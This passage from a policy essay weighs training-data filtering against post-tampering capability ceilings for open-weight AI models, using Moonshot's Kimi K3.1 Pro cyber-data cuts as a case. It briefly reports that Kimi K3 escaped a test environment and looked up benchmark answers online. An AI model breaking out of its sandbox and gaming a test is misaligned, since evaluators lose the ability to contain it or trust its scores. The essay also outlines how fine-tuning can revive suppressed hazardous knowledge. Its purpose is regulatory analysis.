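| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Tiers set by each developer | All versions that create the risk, including those without safeguards | Listed as an example |
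| California's SB 53 | Binding | Thresholds set by each developer | Developer decides | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Thresholds set by each developer | Developer decides | Not required |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft guidance | No fixed ceiling | Developer decides | Not required |
| White House review | Voluntary | None reported | Open-weight models reportedly exempt | None reported |
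| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No binding safety standards, but a power to block models | None reported | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | None reported | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Power to block models and limit capability growth | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's framework | Company policy | High threshold | For gpt-oss, the model after malicious fine-tuning | Used for gpt-oss |
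| Meta's framework | Company policy | All the capabilities needed for a threat | A version tested with tools attackers might use | Not required |

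## Checking a filtering rule compared with checking a ceiling

No current law requires developers to filter training data, and none sets a fixed ceiling on what an open-weight model can do after tampering. A legislature that added either rule would need a way to check compliance. An inspector checking a filtering rule would mostly examine private records of what the developer did before and during training. Checking a ceiling would mean testing the finished model, and the result would depend on how hard anyone tried to raise its score.

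### What an inspector of a filter has to see

If a rule requires developers to remove text on dangerous pathogens before pretraining, an inspector needs the data before and after filtering, the filter itself, measurements of its errors, and a record showing that the released model was trained on the filtered data.

The errors matter because even an accurate filter can miss a lot of text. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test. In a collection of 500 million documents, one million of them hazardous, a filter that misses 2% of the hazardous ones would leave 20,000, or about one in every 25,000 remaining documents. An inspector who read 3,000 of the remaining documents at random would have about an 11% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to check about 75,000, which is practical only with another automated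 classifier that also makes errors.

Good scores on labelled examples are not enough either. An inspector who checked only accuracy would have approved the Anthropic filter that failed to lower the model's score on hazardous questions.

Checking that the developer trained the released model only on the filtered data is harder still. In one possible method, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, having first given the regulator a hash of the filtered data, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The inspector later picks an interval at random, repeats that stretch of training on the same data, and compares the result with the developer's next saved copy. The two won't match exactly because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept. The record also has to cover every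 stage of training up to the published file, or the developer could add hazardous text in a later stage that nobody checks.

Outsiders can see almost none of this. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that researchers and standards groups still debate how much of the training process even an "open-source" developer must disclose. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing the removed documents would give attackers a ready-made collection of hazardous text. The inspector therefore has to work confidentially, which means everyone else has to trust the inspector.

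Model cards often omit how much text the developer removed, as Casper and colleagues noted, so a reader can't tell whether a filter took out one document in ten or one in ten thousand.

The inspection also has to happen before training. If an inspector finds a serious flaw in the filter afterwards, the developer can't remove the text from the model and would have to pretrain it again. For gpt-oss-120b, that would have cost roughly $6 million in computing alone. A regulator would be under pressure to overlook the flaw once the model was finished. But approving the filter in advance means deciding what counts as hazardous months before anyone knows how capable the model will be.

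### What the weights reveal about a filter

Published weights are poor evidence of what a developer removed from the training data. A low score on hazardous biology might come from filtering, but also from refusals, unlearning or a generally weak model. A high score doesn't prove that the developer skipped filtering, because some filters have little effect.

Fine-tuning can help show whether hazardous knowledge is missing from a model or only suppressed, because training on unrelated text can revive suppressed knowledge but can't supply missing knowledge. If a supposedly filtered model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge jumps after such training, the model probably already had the knowledge. A slow rise that depends on relevant text is consistent with filtering, but also with a model that learned little about the subject for some other reason.

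A model that recites long passages of a hazardous document was almost certainly trained on its text. If it can't recite the document, that shows very little, because models can't reproduce most of their training text. Outsiders can therefore sometimes show that a developer didn't filter out the documents it claimed to, but they can't confirm from the weights that it did.

### Who tests a ceiling

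Someone checking a ceiling doesn't need the training data. They need the weights, a test of the hazardous capability, and an agreed attacker budget.

The developer is the obvious candidate to run the tests, since it has the weights before anyone else and knows how to train the model. But it also has the strongest reason to test weakly. It could use poor training data, simple tools or few attempts per question, and then truthfully report that the model stayed below the threshold. For example, a developer that tried only text-based attacks on Che and colleagues' unlearned models would have missed most of the capability that tampering restored.

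A regulator could make weak testing harder by requiring a minimum set of attacks. It could also require a positive control, in which the developer applies the same tampering to a comparison model known to contain hidden hazardous knowledge. If the tampering fails to bring out that knowledge, a low score on the new model is not reassuring. The regulator could also make developers register their thresholds before testing, which would address METR's complaint that OpenAI never showed its own.

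Independent testers have less reason to be lenient, but before release they depend on the developer for access. That limited what the British and American institutes could do with Kimi K3. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, their overall estimate of its capability was based on a single benchmark, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. A government with the power to demand weights before release could test more thoroughly, including by fine-tuning, but it would have to protect the weights from theft.

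After release, outsiders can test the model without permission. If they get a genuine score above the ceiling within the budget, the model breaks the rule. Constantin recounts that Kimi K3 once escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, so testers need to check that a high score comes from skill.

Few outsiders have the hardware to fine-tune the largest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its Hugging Face page. At one byte per weight, loading it would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips, and fine-tuning usually needs several times as much memory. In practice, the outsiders who could do it would be governments, rival companies and a few well-funded research groups.

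Someone else might get a released model to exceed the developer's declared maximum within the same budget. It would then be too late to stop people downloading that model, but the regulator could insist on independent testing of the developer's later ones.

### Moonshot's cuts to hacking data

Moonshot presented the removal of data as part of its case for publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Baptista (2026), in the Reuters report *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, says that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the overall frontier of cyber capability.

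*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on the announcement, describes the cuts in more detail. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. It traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, the stage between the main part of pretraining and the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. For the open release, it removed the security data from both.

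This may not be pretraining data filtering, since K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training and neither Baptista nor Maier reports that Moonshot pretrained K3 again. "Training corpus" could include the original pretraining data, but "mid-training" suggests that it doesn't. An inspector enforcing a pretraining filter would first have to establish whether the original pretraining data was filtered.

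#### A difference of two tasks?

Moonshot measured the effect on a private test of exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The flaws were recent ones in software such as the Linux kernel, and a model had three attempts at each. Constantin gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
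| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points. Without them, the model would have gained 57.2 points over K3, so the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the gain.

Even this may overstate what Moonshot has shown. The four percentages match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. If the test had only 21 tasks, the measured effect of the cuts is two tasks, which could easily be chance. The test may have been larger, since 42 or 63 tasks would also fit, but the percentages give little reason for confidence.

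The cuts also moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, to just below it, so a marginal rule based on this test might have allowed the released version and stopped the version without the cuts. Moonshot chose a more permissive comparison. Maier reports that the company argued K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

#### What outsiders could confirm

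The weights are out. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication on 5 November.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI's later comparison of K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. On a small company network with a 23-step path to full control, K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, at a cost of about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had solved. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI had planted attack paths in the easier two.

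These results support Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro is behind the closed frontier, though not necessarily behind every closed model that was three months old. They provide no evidence about the cuts, because AISI did not test exploit development, the skill in Moonshot's comparison, and had no version without the cuts to test.

| Moonshot's claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The weights are public | Anyone |
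| K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models | Anyone with suitable tests and hardware |
| The released version scores 81.0% | Only people who have Moonshot's test |
| A version without the cuts scores 90.5% | Only Moonshot, unless it shares that version |
| Moonshot removed security data at two stages | Only Moonshot, unless it opens its records |

Moonshot's comparison and AISI's tests also leave out tampering. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, but AISI did not retrain the model. Moonshot compared two versions it had trained itself. The 90.5% score roughly indicates what the model could do if it were trained with the missing data on Moonshot's scale. How much of the difference an ordinary attacker could recover is unknown.

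Maier credits Moonshot with stating a principle and publishing numbers, and suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. This would be useful because outsiders can't reconstruct the unfiltered version from the published weights. But although Moonshot advertises its cuts, it has disclosed much less than an inspector would need. Maier points out that the announcement leaves out the amount of computing and the make-up of the training data.

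### Is filtering easier to enforce?

A filtering rule is arguably easier to check than a ceiling. Filtering leaves behind code, logs, removed documents and employees who know what happened, so if a developer lies about it, an investigator can prove the lie with documents or a whistleblower's testimony. A dispute over a ceiling can turn into an argument about whether the testers tried hard enough. Filtering also withstands casual tampering, since neither removing refusals nor fine-tuning on unrelated text restores facts the model never learned.

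This is right about proving compliance, at least for an inspector with legal access to the records. But a regulator could have perfect records of a filter and still approve a dangerous model. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and detected no substantial effect. Moonshot cut security data and still published a model that solved 81% of its hacking tasks. Undoing a filter on a small model also costs less than $100 where suitable data is available.

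A stricter rule could require the filter to catch, for instance, 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set that the regulator keeps secret. That would be easier to check than a ceiling and would rule out perfunctory filtering, but it would test only the filter. The model may still learn a good deal from the hazardous text that gets through, as Roland and colleagues' filtered model did when half the labels were hidden.

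The choice also depends on the field, since a filtering rule makes much more sense for biology than for hacking. Maier concludes from Moonshot's account that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came with broad coding data. (The first claim is debatable, since the reinforcement learning included security tasks.) If ordinary programming supplies most of the skill, a developer can fully comply with a filtering rule and barely reduce the model's hacking ability, and only a ceiling would limit it.

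### Requiring a filter and testing the result

A combined rule could use a tampering test to check whether the filter had worked. Before the main training run, the developer would train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and then fine-tune both on hazardous text up to the attacker budget. If the filtered model ended up just as capable as the unfiltered one, the developer could improve the filter before starting the full run. The small models would probably understate the filter's effect, because filtering has so far made a bigger difference in larger models. After the full run, an independent tester would tamper with the finished model and compare its best score with the ceiling. If the score was above the ceiling, the developer could still offer the model as a hosted service, with monitoring.

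The filter and the test would partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The filter will miss some documents, but the test may show that the model learned from them. Testers will miss some attacks, and filtering limits what those attacks can do because they can't draw out knowledge that the model doesn't have. A low score after tampering is also easier to believe when the training records explain it.

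Requiring every developer to filter training data would burden those whose models would stay under the ceiling anyway, perhaps because the models are small. It would be better to require the ceiling and treat an inspected filter as evidence. Suppose real concern begins at a score of 60. A regulator might require a best score of no more than 50 from a developer who discloses nothing about the training data, and allow 55 from one whose filter has passed inspection. Developers would then have a reason to filter well and keep good records, and those with harmless models could skip filtering.

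### A safe harbour

A government can also offer developers something in return for meeting such conditions, as Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, October 2026). Leading American developers want a "safe harbour" from antitrust law, which would protect them from penalties when they cooperate on security. One of their concerns is distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Under the proposal, companies that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

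The main attraction is that models are evaluated before release. Companies would also join by choice, in exchange for a freedom to cooperate that they already want. That freedom might improve the evaluations if it let companies share filters and hazardous test data that are expensive to build separately.

But the safe harbour's value as a safety measure would depend on evaluators testing the model after tampering, because refusal training might be enough for the released version to pass. Evaluators might also hesitate to fail a model, because the company would then miss its scheduled date. Letting the company substitute an older or smaller model would reduce this pressure.

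A safe harbour could instead protect open-weight developers from liability for what others do with their models. Giving this protection for filtering alone would be a mistake, since a developer could qualify with cuts as limited as Moonshot's. The incentive would be much better if developers also had to pass an independent tampering test and lost the protection for concealing bad results.

### Foreign developers and copies already published

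An American antitrust exemption offers nothing to Moonshot or DeepSeek, although the Manhattan Institute describes Chinese developers as the global default for open-weight AI.

Filtering rules are especially hard to apply abroad. A European or American inspector can ask a Chinese developer for its training records, and can threaten to close a market to it, but has no independent way to check the records it provides. A ceiling is easier to check because testers need only the published weights, whoever trained the model. They can show that a foreign model exceeds the ceiling, but that doesn't take the model out of circulation.

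Governments have some power over the companies that host these models. The Manhattan Institute notes that any firm with servers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI or Fireworks, can offer a Chinese open-weight model to its customers. A government could forbid firms in its jurisdiction to host a model that had failed a ceiling test. With a model as large as K3.1 Pro, this would cut off most casual users, who lack the hardware to run it. But a well-resourced attacker could still run a private copy or find a host elsewhere.

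The Chinese government has direct authority over Moonshot, which other governments lack, and it may use it. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Baptista reports that the draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro a week later. If the controls treated publishing a general-purpose model's weights as exporting such a tool, China could stop a release that no American or European rule could prevent.

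American export controls on chips act earlier, by making it harder to train a capable model. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin. Whether or not the accusation is true, the controls did not prevent the release of K3 or K3.1 Pro, though they may have slowed Moonshot down. Export controls also can't restrict the copies of those weights that people have already downloaded.

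### The cost to biology and security work

Filtering removes useful text along with the hazardous text, and even the hazardous text can matter to people who develop vaccines or gene therapies. They would get a model with less knowledge of their field.

The low cost of undoing a filter would help some legitimate laboratories. A virology laboratory with computing staff could restore a protein model's ability to work with viruses by training it on public sequences, for the same $79 or less that an attacker would pay. A small clinic without that expertise would be left with the weaker model. If researchers find a way to make relearning difficult, legitimate laboratories will lose this option too and will need supervised access to an unfiltered version.

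Sparing legitimate users is harder in cybersecurity. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. But attack and defence overlap heavily, so cuts that weaken attacks probably weaken some defensive work too. Moonshot's published scores for its cuts cover only attack. A regulator could ask developers to report how well the filtered and unfiltered versions find and repair flaws, to see what defenders lose.

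A ceiling would at least let a developer look for the method that harms defenders least, such as keeping data on finding flaws and dropping data on exploiting them. Moonshot's result suggests this would be difficult, since its model kept most of its attacking skill after the security data was removed. Under a low ceiling, a developer might have to choose between publishing a model that is worse at programming and keeping the weights private while giving vetted defenders hosted access.
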